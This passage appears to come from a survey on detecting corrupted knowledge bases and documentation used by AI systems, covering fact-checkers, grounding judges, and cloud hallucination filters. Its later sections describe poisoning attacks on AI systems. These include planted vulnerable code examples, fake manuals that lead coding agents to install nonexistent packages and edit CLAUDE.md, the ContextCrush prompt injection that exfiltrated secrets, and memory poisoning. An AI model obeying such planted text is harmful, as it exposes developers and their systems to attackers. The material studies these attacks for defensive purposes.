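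If 100 of 10,000 claims in a knowledge base were false, a checker with the frontier model's error rates would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 true ones, even if it already had the right document for every claim.

AggreFact-CNN is the dataset whose errors most resemble in-place edits. Its news summaries are often right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore, which checks a summary in parts, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for low-cost model A. Reading one sentence at a time accounted for 8 of the 15 cases that only GauntletScore got right.

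Comparing the numbers in a claim with those in its source can catch altered numbers, but it can also reject supported claims. GauntletScore's rule for this rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A supported claim can fail the comparison when the source gives the same quantity in other units or rounds it differently. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which MiniCheck rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

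They also found that most examples in LLM-AggreFact require little more than finding matching text, and that few involve calculation. They may have exaggerated this, because they studied only examples that GPT-4o-mini had labelled correctly, which left out about 21% of the set and probably many of the hardest cases. Still, MiniCheck and ThinknCheck did little better than guessing on claims that required arithmetic.

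### Wrong labels in the test sets

Some of these checkers' apparent errors are errors in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Software picked out 344 examples where at least one model disagreed with the official label and gave sound reasons. Human reviewers judged 117 of these (6.7% of all examples) to be mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) to be ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, and the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 73% to 85%.

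These corrections favour large models somewhat, because people reviewed a label only if a large model's answer differed from it. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their error rates to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

The effect was especially large for the news summaries in the AggreFact-CNN sample, where the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Some of the 24 summaries that GauntletScore supposedly missed may therefore have been accurate.

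Other labels are too lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often approve a text when most of it is right. They had five models judge each sentence of summaries that people had labelled accurate. In the part of LLM-AggreFact outside the CNN summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 40% of the approved texts. A person checked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and confirmed 22. A benchmark with such labels penalises a checker for noticing a single false detail, which is what detecting corruption requires.

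Medical test sets have a related problem. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that annotators reading medical answers for the first time missed both major and minor errors that other reviewers later confirmed. A detector that flags something outside the answer key may therefore have found a real error the annotators missed.

### Checking Wikipedia's citations

A checker can start with a claim's footnote, where the editor has already named the evidence. SIDE, a system that Fabio Petroni and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, checks whether a page cited in a Wikipedia article supports the sentence that cites it. It also searches 134 million web pages for better evidence. A model trained on existing Wikipedia citations scores the cited page and the alternatives, and SIDE suggests a replacement if an alternative scores higher.

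For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their sentences, human judges preferred SIDE's suggested source to the existing one 70% of the time. In a separate trial, Wikipedia users chose SIDE's first suggestion twice as often as the original citation.

These results show that SIDE can find weak citations, but not how many planted errors it would catch. If someone changed the year of Laika's flight from 1957 to 1958, the cited page would still match the rest of the sentence, so the page's score might fall only slightly. SIDE also searches for pages that support a sentence, so if another website repeated the wrong year, SIDE could recommend that website as a better source.

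LLM-AggreFact includes WiCE, which tests the same task using Wikipedia claims and the web pages they cite. Two of the leading models scored 87% on it, and GauntletScore scored 82%. GauntletScore caught 93% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 29% of the supported ones, often because it was too strict about paraphrases or trivial missing details. At that rate, Wikipedia editors would have to examine many good citations.

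### Checking against structured data

A database of facts makes some comparisons much simpler. A program can split the altered sentence into "Sputnik 2", "launch date" and "November 1958", then look up the date in Wikidata. Once it has identified the right entity and property, it can compare the two dates exactly, without embeddings or an entailment model.

Wikidata can be wrong too. For example, someone once changed its entry for Bulgaria's national anthem to "Despacito". ProVe, a tool by Gabriel Amaral, Odinaldo Rodrigues and Elena Simperl, checks Wikidata entries against their own references. It turns an entry into a sentence, selects relevant passages from the cited page and checks whether they entail the sentence. On pages with enough text, it was 87.5% accurate at deciding whether the reference supported the entry.

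Daniel Alber and colleagues described a similar check for medical text in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They mainly studied poisoned training data, but the check examines text, so it could also screen a medical knowledge base. It extracts relationships from a passage, such as a drug treating a disease, and looks for each one in a knowledge graph with more than 20,000 medical concepts and 400,000 relationships between them. If any relationship has no match, the system flags the passage.

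The check caught 91.9% of the passages containing harmful misinformation. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 85.7%, so its precision was about 80%. Both figures are high compared with the screening methods discussed earlier, but precision would fall in a reference work where false passages are rare.

The method also treats anything missing from the graph as false, so it would flag a new treatment until someone added it. Many medical errors don't fit this format. A link between a drug and a disease doesn't specify the dose, so the check could pass a page that recommends ten times the right amount. It could also pass advice that is correct for adults but dangerous for infants.

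### Agents that investigate

An agent can follow evidence from one source to another instead of running one fixed search. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests agents as Wikipedia reviewers. Each agent receives flagged edits to articles on obscure subjects and can browse a local copy of the encyclopedia. Some of the false claims are plausible within their own article but conflict with another one, and some edits cite a real source for invented content. The agent has to visit three or four articles to investigate a case properly. The test also includes acceptable edits that a moderation program flagged by mistake, so an agent can't do well by rejecting everything.

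*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) applies a similar test to a research paper written by an AI system. The researchers planted 36 errors in the paper, then had audit agents label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The agents had no network access, so they relied on the project's own files. An error counted as caught only if an agent labeled the claim "misrepresented". This standard makes sense if nobody will follow up on uncertain claims, but it gives no credit for "uncertain" labels that would have led a person to the error.

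Having agents check one another can help. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents verified claims separately and then reviewed each other's verdicts. The verdicts were more accurate after review, and they were about as accurate when the weaker agent reviewed the stronger one as when the stronger reviewed the weaker. *DeepFact* attributes this to the reviewer having only the evidence the agents have already found. A second agent would therefore be most useful if it searched different sources.

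### DEDUCE

False claims can also reach an assistant in the user's own question, or in text that the user pastes from a corrupted page. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, built a system called DEDUCE that checks this input before answering. It splits the input into single claims c₁, …, cₙ and makes two kinds of check:

- F(cᵢ) = 1 if claim i is false, and 0 otherwise.
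- C(cᵢ, cⱼ) = 1 if claims i and j contradict each other, and 0 otherwise.

If any of these values is 1, DEDUCE summarises the errors. One copy of the model then proposes how to correct them, another criticises the proposal, and a third settles any dispute before the system answers. An input with ten claims has 45 possible pairs, so checking long documents this way would take a lot of computation.

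Wang and colleagues tested DEDUCE on MisFactQA, their own set of questions with false or contradictory premises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Worked examples" means the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers but used none of DEDUCE's steps.

| Model | No help | Worked examples | DEDUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.0 | 49.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
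| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2 | 36.2 | 57.8 |

DEDUCE also reduced how often the false premise completely misled Llama, from 57% of questions to 11%. But worked examples alone provided most of Llama's gain in accuracy. With the larger DeepSeek-V3, worked examples alone were almost as accurate as DEDUCE (83.8% versus 84.6%).

The claim-by-claim diagnosis is central to DEDUCE's design, but when Wang and colleagues removed it from the Llama version, accuracy fell only from 70% to 66%. Removing the planning stage instead lowered accuracy to 45%. The rates for misled and corrected answers cover only questions that contain an error, so they don't measure how often DEDUCE would "correct" a true statement.

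DEDUCE splits and checks claims like the other systems in this section, but it doesn't search for outside evidence. It judges each claim from what the model learned in training, so it can't verify private facts. Its check for contradictions could still help if the pasted text gave two different figures for the same thing.

### Corrupted evidence

A system that does search becomes dependent on what it finds. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured the effect by damaging the evidence on purpose. The test used 190 claims in each of four languages, nearly all of them false or misleading. The evidence came from professional fact-checking articles, after a model had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then corrupted the articles in four ways:

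- **Random drop** deletes sentences at random.
- **Targeted drop** deletes the sentences most similar to the claim.
- **Misleading edit** changes details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- **Replacement mix** swaps sentences for unrelated ones in the same language.

Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the chosen sentences. Misleading edits did the most damage, and replacement mix generally did the least. With English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% on the original articles, 56% after targeted drop at the 40% level, and 22% after misleading edits at the same level. Misleading edits at the 70% level reduced its score to 17%.

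These scores seem to measure how often the model answered "refuted", whether or not that was the right label. Shah describes them as accuracy on claims whose correct label is "refuted", but the German score of 70.5% corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, and only 109 German claims had that label. A change of verdict also isn't always a mistake, because "not enough evidence" is the correct answer if someone has deleted the sentences that disprove a claim.

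Misleading edits are harmful because an altered sentence gives a model a reason to reach the wrong verdict, whereas a deleted one leaves a gap that the model may notice. The written explanations also gave little warning. On the more severe misleading edits in English, one judging model scored Llama's explanations at 15.5 out of 25, down from 19 with the original evidence. Shah tested only two small models, so the losses may be smaller with current ones, but even a better model can't recover a fact from a page that no longer contains it.

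### When outside evidence can't settle a claim

The open web may contain the same falsehood as the knowledge base, sometimes because one copied the other. In February 2009, an anonymous editor added the invented forename "Wilhelm" to the German Wikipedia article on the politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. Several news outlets repeated it, and Wikipedia editors then used one of their reports as evidence that the name was real. A system like SAFE could also have accepted those reports as evidence.

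A list of approved sources would exclude a personal site like the one with Thomas Germain's hot dog article, but it wouldn't have prevented the Guttenberg error, because established news organisations had published the false name. To catch such cases, a checker would have to find out where each source got its information, or at least look for a source published before the suspicious edit.

A search often finds nothing that settles the claim. In the study by Niwa and colleagues, human annotators couldn't confirm or refute 29% of the claims, although they had about nine pages for each one and only two of the 1,913 claims had no pages at all. Treating these claims as false would flag many true but obscure facts, while accepting them all would let in inventions like bixonimania. The safest verdict is "unverified", but someone then has to decide what an agent may do with these claims.

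Evidence can also be correct for a different date than the claim. In the same study, the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so a checker needs to know when a claim is supposed to be true.

Private facts are the hardest to check. No public website gives the backup period of an ordinary company, and a search may instead return another company's policy or general advice about backups, which a checker could mistake for evidence. The only useful evidence outside the wiki is in the company's own records and systems, such as a signed policy or the settings of its backup software.

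## Grounding checks by LLM judges

A grounding check compares an answer only with the passages the system retrieved to write it. It needs no outside evidence, so it works on private documents, and cloud providers sell it as protection against hallucinations. The check can show that a model has departed from its sources, but an answer that repeats a false source will pass.

### How a grounding check works

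The checker is usually an LLM judge, a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade another model's output. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. *Ragas* (2023), which introduced a set of automatic measures for RAG systems, divides the work into two steps:

1. The judge rewrites the answer as a list of separate statements.
2. For each statement, it decides whether the passages support it. The prompt, which *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reproduces, asks for a brief explanation before each yes or no.

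The faithfulness score is the share of statements with support:

F = |V| / |S|

Here, |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number that the judge marked as supported. An answer with four statements, three of them supported, scores 0.75. Nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison, so a company can run the check on every question its users ask.

DeepEval, another evaluation tool, defines faithfulness as the absence of statements that contradict the retrieved passages. Under this definition, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for answers written from retrieved passages. Answers written without any passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for them to contradict. Under the Ragas definition, those without passages would score close to 0.

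### A corrupted runbook

Suppose a company's runbook, a page of operating instructions, says to make backups nightly and keep them for 30 days. Someone changes 30 to 3. An agent then has to state the company's backup policy. It could repeat the 3-day figure and cite the page, or give the correct figure of 30 days, which it might know from a note it saved before the edit.

| Statement | Answer with "3 days" | Answer with "30 days" |
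|---|---|---|
| The company makes backups nightly | supported | supported |
| It keeps them for the stated period | supported | not supported |
| Faithfulness score | 2/2 = 1.0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Is the period correct? | no | yes |

The judge's scores are correct, because 3 days is the figure in the runbook and the citation is accurate. A more capable judge would therefore give the same scores.

The score can also penalise a useful warning. If the agent answers that the runbook specifies 3 days but that this is unusually short, the passages support only the first statement, so a strict judge would give this answer 0.5 too. A developer who picks models or prompts by their faithfulness scores may therefore end up with an agent that omits such warnings.

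In Giri and colleagues' Evaluation Agent, the grounding score alone missed every poisoned sample. It flagged one sample, which the published accuracy implies was clean. It missed the poisoned samples partly because the score defaults to 0.5 when no passage clearly supports the answer, and the system flags only scores below 0.5. Giri and colleagues also didn't record how often the model repeated the planted falsehood. A more direct test would compare the scores of answers that repeat a falsehood with those of answers that reject it.

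### Leaderboards for grounding

FACTS Grounding is a benchmark that measures how closely models keep to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so one unsupported detail fails a long answer. The judges also fail responses that avoid the question. For example, if the user asks why revenue fell, the reply that the company "faced challenges" is fully grounded but doesn't explain the fall. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

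The table shows results from December 2025, before the current generation of models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models answered difficult questions from memory. The correct answers were all on Wikipedia.

| Model | Grounding | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
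| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Keeping to a document and recalling facts are separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on factual knowledge but no higher on grounding. A high grounding score is a good sign when the documents are right, but with a corrupted runbook, a model that scored 100% would be the most likely to repeat the error and answer "3 days".

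Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard of hallucination rates. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's detection model scores every summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with harder articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were also above 10%.

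Vectara instructs the model not to use its internal knowledge and to output only the summary. A model that corrected a false date in an article, or even pointed it out, would break these rules. The leaderboard therefore counts a faithful summary of a false article as a success.

### What cloud providers sell

Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes a grounding check in Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check needs a reference source, the user's query and the model's response. It covers summaries, paraphrases and answers to questions. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists two kinds of score, grounding and relevance, each between 0 and 1. The customer sets a threshold, and the filter can block a response that doesn't meet it.

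If the grounding score worked like the Ragas formula, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would show the user "3 days" and block "30 days". AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024) nevertheless lists "truthfulness" among the protections offered. It also describes the filter more precisely, as catching responses that are factually incorrect "based on a reference source".

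Microsoft's grounding detector is part of Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft says it fine-tuned a language model for entailment because a general model missed too many unsupported claims when asked whether an answer was grounded. *Groundedness detection filter* describes a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower mode that adds an explanation. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the source.

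Microsoft illustrates the rewriting with an answer that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065, which the service changes to 1066 to match the source. In another example, it changes a product's version number from v2.1 to v2.2. Both corrections depend on the source being right. If someone had changed the source to 1065, the service would presumably replace a correct 1066 with the wrong year. In the runbook case, it would change "30 days" to "3 days". Microsoft advertises that the correction happens before users see the answer.

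The service can make an answer wrong even when the source isn't corrupted. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, while the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The expected correction changes the answer to 4.5% and leaves out the date. If the rate had risen to 5% since July 2024, the service would have replaced a current figure with an old one.

The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft itself cautions that the tool improves reliability but does not guarantee perfect results. A company that uses automatic correction should at least log the agent's original answers, because a conflict between an original answer and the source page may be the only visible sign that someone changed the page.

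Microsoft Research points out that existing checks usually compare one output with its source, while many agents produce a chain of intermediate texts. One step might summarise the runbook, and the next might use that summary to write a script that deletes old backups. If each step correctly copies "3 days" from the one before, a grounding check at every step will pass.

### How often judges are wrong

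Judges also make mistakes on the question they are designed to answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared several models' judgments with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 rated as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall figures. The first three models judged the original FACTS Grounding benchmark. The last two judge the current one, using a revised prompt.

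| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 68 (15%) | 3 of 252 (1%) | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 68 (29%) | 29 of 252 (12%) | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 of 68 (28%) | 54 of 252 (21%) | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 72% |

Both current judges are less accurate than a judge that called every response grounded, which would be right 79% of the time. They are still the better choice because they catch ungrounded responses, and that judge would catch none. But most of their flags are false alarms. People agreed with 46 of GPT-5's 115 flags.

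Each of these long responses needed a single verdict. A judge would probably do better on a one-line answer about backups. Newer models may also agree with people more often.

Changing the judge can change a grounding score a lot even when the answers stay the same. On these 320 responses, the three original judges passed 86% on average and the two current ones 70%, while people passed 79%. The change of judges probably explains much of the fall in the leaderboard's top score, from 83.6% in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later, since the requests were the same and the models were newer. A company that tracks its own grounding score could see a similar drop after upgrading the judge and mistake it for a problem with its documents.

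Models can also favour their own writing, which is why FACTS Grounding uses judges from two companies. This bias doesn't always show. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged slightly more of its own responses as hallucinated than of OpenAI's o3-mini's (31 against 29), although the other two judges ranked Gemini first. A majority vote among the three judges could improve the verdicts, but on one set of questions o3-mini alone did better.

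Adding judges does not help detect a corrupted source, because they would all be given the same runbook, and their verdict that it supports "3 days" would be correct.

Wording can also affect the score. Giri and colleagues found that an opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowered an answer's support score even when the answer was correct. Qwen, which wrote long and cautious answers, had an average trust score of about 0.64 on clean samples, compared with 0.83 for Llama. The best threshold for flagging an answer was 0.43 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama. Their checker was a small entailment model, so an LLM judge may be less sensitive to phrasing. Still, a blunt answer from a corrupted page could outscore a cautious answer from an accurate one.

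### Asking whether the answer is true

A developer could instead ask the judge whether the answer is true. The judge then has to rely on its own training or a search rather than the retrieved passages, which makes it a fact-checker with the limits described in earlier sections.

The best model answered only 76% of the questions correctly in the FACTS memory test, which deliberately used difficult ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues report a best score of 84% on a different set of hard questions, for which models could search the web.

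LLM judges can do very well on some subjects. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and marked their errors himself. The best judging models identified known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. But the benchmark covers only one researcher's biography, and he could say with authority which statements were false. Someone checking a runbook can't do that unless they already know the correct facts, such as the retention period.

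A judge and an answering model from the same family will also tend to lack the same facts, so the judge needs the option to answer "unknown", or it will have to guess.

Persuasive text is a greater danger to a judge of truth than to a judge that only checks grounding. To pass a grounding check, an attacker only has to state the false value plainly. A judge of truth might reject the bare value but accept it with a story about a recent correction, as answering models often did with CorruptRAG. The text around a claim can also sway a judge, as Niwa and colleagues found with small models, so a judge of truth should probably see only the claim and independent evidence, without the retrieved passages.

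The two questions are more informative together than either is alone:

| | Judge finds the answer true | Judge finds the answer false |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support it** | normal answer | the page may be corrupted or out of date |
| **Passages don't support it** | the page may omit the fact or state it wrongly | probable hallucination |

If the knowledge base supports a false answer, the error probably came from the knowledge base. Otherwise, it probably came from the model. The judge can only make this distinction for facts it can check independently, which excludes most of a private runbook.

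### Checking the page instead of the answer

A grounding check is much more useful for detecting corruption when it tests the page itself. The developer can use the same judge, giving it the page in place of the answer and a more trustworthy document in place of the retrieved passages.

The trustworthy document could be the source that the page cites. If the runbook cites a signed retention policy that says 30 days, the judge will find no support for "3 days". Microsoft's example with the two version numbers is the same comparison on a smaller scale. The company can run this check once per edit, before the new text enters the index, rather than for every question.

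False alarms remain a problem, as they were when GauntletScore checked Wikipedia claims against the pages they cited. The check also requires a cited document that the attacker can't edit, and it should confirm that the edit didn't switch the citation to another source.

Many runbook pages cite no sources, so the judge can instead compare the new version with the old one. Ordinary software can list every changed word, but the list will be long if someone rewrites three paragraphs and changes 30 to 3 along the way. A judge can ignore the rewording and report the one changed fact.

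The comparison has to run in both directions, because each misses some edits:

| Edit | New claims checked against the old version | Old claims checked against the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 30 days to 3 | flags "3 days" | flags "30 days" |
| Adds a false claim | flags the addition | finds nothing |
| Deletes the exception for legal holds | may find nothing | flags the missing exception |

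In the last row, the instruction in both versions is to keep backups for 30 days, but the new version omits an exception that was in the old one. A lenient judge could accept the shorter sentence as supported. The omission is obvious once the judge looks for the exception in the new version, which makes this method one of the few that can find a deleted qualifier.

Neither direction shows which version is true. A legitimate extension from 30 days to 90 produces the same flags as an attack, and so does correcting an old mistake. A company could keep the old version in the index until someone confirms the flagged claims. This would delay legitimate updates, but the agent would not delete 27 days of backups in the meantime.

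## Checking technical documentation and agent memory

Agents act directly on both software manuals and their own saved notes. A manual is easier to check than a runbook because a checker can run the program it describes. Saved notes are harder to check because the page a note was based on may have changed or disappeared.

### How coding agents get documentation

A coding agent writes and runs software. It needs documentation because libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, keep changing after the model's training ends. The agent may read a project's README file, search the web or fetch llms.txt, a file that some companies publish to describe their products to AI systems.

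An agent can also use a documentation service such as Context7 or Context Hub. When a developer asks for a payment page, for example, the agent requests the manual for the payment library, and the service places the text in the model's context. Anyone can propose a page for Context Hub on GitHub, and a maintainer approves it. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (Shmueli, 2026) reports that nothing checks the content between that approval and the agent's context.

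### Planted code examples

Some systems retrieve code examples and have a model write new code based on them. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested how much harm a single bad example can do. They took safe code for a common task, such as downloading a file, and added a specific weakness, such as letting users request files they shouldn't see. They then added comments describing the code as secure.

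They planted 85 of these examples, one per task, among 12,053 genuine entries. The system always retrieved the planted example among its top three results. The attack put the chosen weakness into the new code for 80% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model. A defence that adds security advice to the prompt lowered this to between 40% and 71%.

These examples closely matched the tasks in the test. An attacker who can't predict what developers will ask for would probably do much worse. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), attackers who didn't know the users' requests had to add one vulnerable example for every entry in the knowledge base to do damage similar to what attackers who knew the requests did with only seven.

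The same paper reports that one poisoned example could make about 48% of the programs written by the model CodeLlama vulnerable. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean knowledge base, because models also write insecure code without poisoning. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of C programs written by models were vulnerable.

### False installation instructions

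Shmueli tested Context Hub in March 2026 with false manuals for two payment services, Plaid and Stripe, served from a local copy. Each manual listed a nonexistent package as required and included an instruction to add it to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidelines that agents read whenever they work on the project. The table combines 80 runs for each of three Claude models.

| Model | Used the fake package in the project | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the developer |
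|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Sonnet | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Opus | 0% | 19% | 49% |

Some Sonnet runs warned about the package but used it anyway. If an attacker later registered the missing name, anyone installing the project's packages would run the attacker's code. The prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which probably raised these rates. Shmueli also develops a competing service.

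In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) used a more neutral prompt that asked agents to set up a project without hinting at security. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. The table totals their results for five of the attacks.

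| False detail in the project's files | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name ("tranformers") | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible misspelling ("azurecore" for "azure-core") | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Untrusted package server on the internet | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Untrusted package server named only in a requirements file | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Package version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 (0%) |

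The agents were good at noticing wrong names but poor at noticing wrong sources, perhaps because many companies legitimately run their own package servers. Detection also depended on the harness. With identical project files, Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI.

The models had information about many of the vulnerable versions but didn't use it. When prompted to check every version against known vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one vulnerable package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. Prompts about package names and sources had no effect on how often the models refused vulnerable versions.

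Similar errors already exist in real documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 8,265 llms.txt and related files on the sites of defence contractors and large companies. Researchers found an unregistered package or domain name in 120 of them. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A Fortune 500 company's machine contacted the server within an hour, followed by a few dozen others. Records of what had started each installation showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved.

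TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes of these errors that require no attacker, such as copying mistakes, abandoned packages and documentation that a language model made up.

### The ContextCrush flaw

Context7 let library maintainers write custom rules for AI assistants and passed them on without filtering, so attackers could send instructions to coding agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, researchers at Noma Labs used a poisoned entry to make an assistant send a developer's secrets to an outside address and delete local files. Upstash, which runs Context7, released a fix on 23 February 2026, five days after the disclosure. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

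The magazine calls the flaw critical, but the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), lists a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10. The attack was a prompt injection rather than factual corruption. Filtering the rules for harmful instructions would probably not stop someone from using the same service to deliver a manual with a wrong default.

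### Testing a manual against the software

Suppose a company's own library has a function, fetch, that downloads data over an encrypted connection. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program that doesn't check the certificate could send a password to an impostor. By default, fetch doesn't check it, so the manual tells programmers to add the setting verify=True. Someone then changes the manual to state that fetch checks certificates by default.

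An agent that believes the false manual leaves the setting out. Its code appears to work, because a connection to a genuine server succeeds whether or not the program checks the certificate. A checker could test the manual in three ways:

1. **Run the manual's example.** It downloads the page as expected, so this test misses the error.
2. **Compare the signature with the source code.** A signature is the line that lists a function's inputs and their defaults. Here it contains verify=False, which contradicts the manual, and software can read it without running anything. But some functions take their real default from a settings file or from another part of the code.
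3. **Test the claimed default.** The checker starts a local server with a self-signed certificate, which no trusted authority has approved, and calls fetch without the setting.

| Server's certificate | Setting | Result if the manual is right | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | default | page downloads | page downloads |
| Self-signed | default | error | page downloads |
| Self-signed | verify=True | error | error |

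The download in the middle row shows that the claim is false. The last row shows that fetch can reject this certificate, so the download succeeded because fetch doesn't check certificates by default. This result applies only to the installed version and its current settings, so the checker should repeat the test after each update.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. A language model reads a function's documentation, lists the behaviour it describes and writes a test for each item. CASCADE runs the tests on the real code. A failure could mean the documentation is wrong or the model wrote a bad test, so CASCADE also has the model write a new version of the function from the documentation and runs the same tests on it. It reports a problem only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new version, and no test does the opposite.

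The documentation for a function in Apache's commons-lang library said that the function ignored capitalisation when checking how a text begins, but it treats "HELLO" and "hello" as different. The comparison happens several layers down in other functions, so a reader could easily miss the error. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, it usually answered no, although running the function reveals the problem immediately.

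CASCADE found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in projects written in Java, C# and Rust, and 10 of them have since been fixed. It favours precision over recall, so it reports nothing if the tests don't cover the false claim or still don't compile after three attempts to repair them. *METAMON* (2025), which also compares documentation with a program's behaviour in tests, had a precision of 72% and a recall of 48% on 9,482 pairs of documentation and code.

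A mismatch may come from a bug in the code rather than an error in the manual. Perhaps the company always meant `fetch` to check certificates. The flag is useful either way, because an agent that relies on the manual would write unsafe code.

Testing is also risky because installing a Python package can run its code. The checker should first verify the package's name, source and version, then run the tests on an isolated machine. Bagmar and Saraf built a check that applies fixed rules to these three details, and they report that it catches most of what the agents miss.

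### What running the code can't test

Running code shows what a setting does, but not whether using it is wise. If a manual advises turning off certificate checks inside the company network on the grounds that the network is safe, the example will run without errors. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) uses the same setting in Python's requests library as an example of a subtle security flaw.

The planted examples in *CodePoisonRAG* also perform the task that the developer asked for. A tester could expose the weakness by requesting a forbidden file, but only if they thought of that attack. *NameTrap* (2026) describes planted code that has no weakness to find. It behaves exactly like the original, but its misleading variable names lead coding agents to write insecure code. Screening text for contradictions can't replace such tests, since the Evaluation Agent caught none of the weakened recommendations in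 its secure-coding test.

Policies are similarly hard to check. The settings of a company's backup software may show that it deletes backups after 3 days, but not whether the company wanted to keep them for 30. A test also can't confirm a manual's explanation of why a team chose one library over another. Checking that requires records from the time or someone who was there.

Agents could test other claims but don't. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave AI security agents false write-ups about software vulnerabilities. The agents rejected claims that contradicted the source code available to them. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected false claims about three famous vulnerabilities, which it had learned about in training. But it accepted all seven false claims about the runtime behavior of software with recently discovered vulnerabilities, such as the claim that a protection blocks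 the attack.

Park and colleagues classified these claims partly by whether the agents believed them, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears. But none of the agents tried to inspect the exact software version or test the running program, which might have settled some of the claims. On five other challenges, telling the agents to separate verified claims from unverified ones cut acceptance from 100% to about zero. The agents could use source code instead in those challenges, and without it the instruction would not have given them a correct answer.

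### How a false memory lasts

A prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, but an assistant with long-term memory may recall a planted fact weeks later, as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

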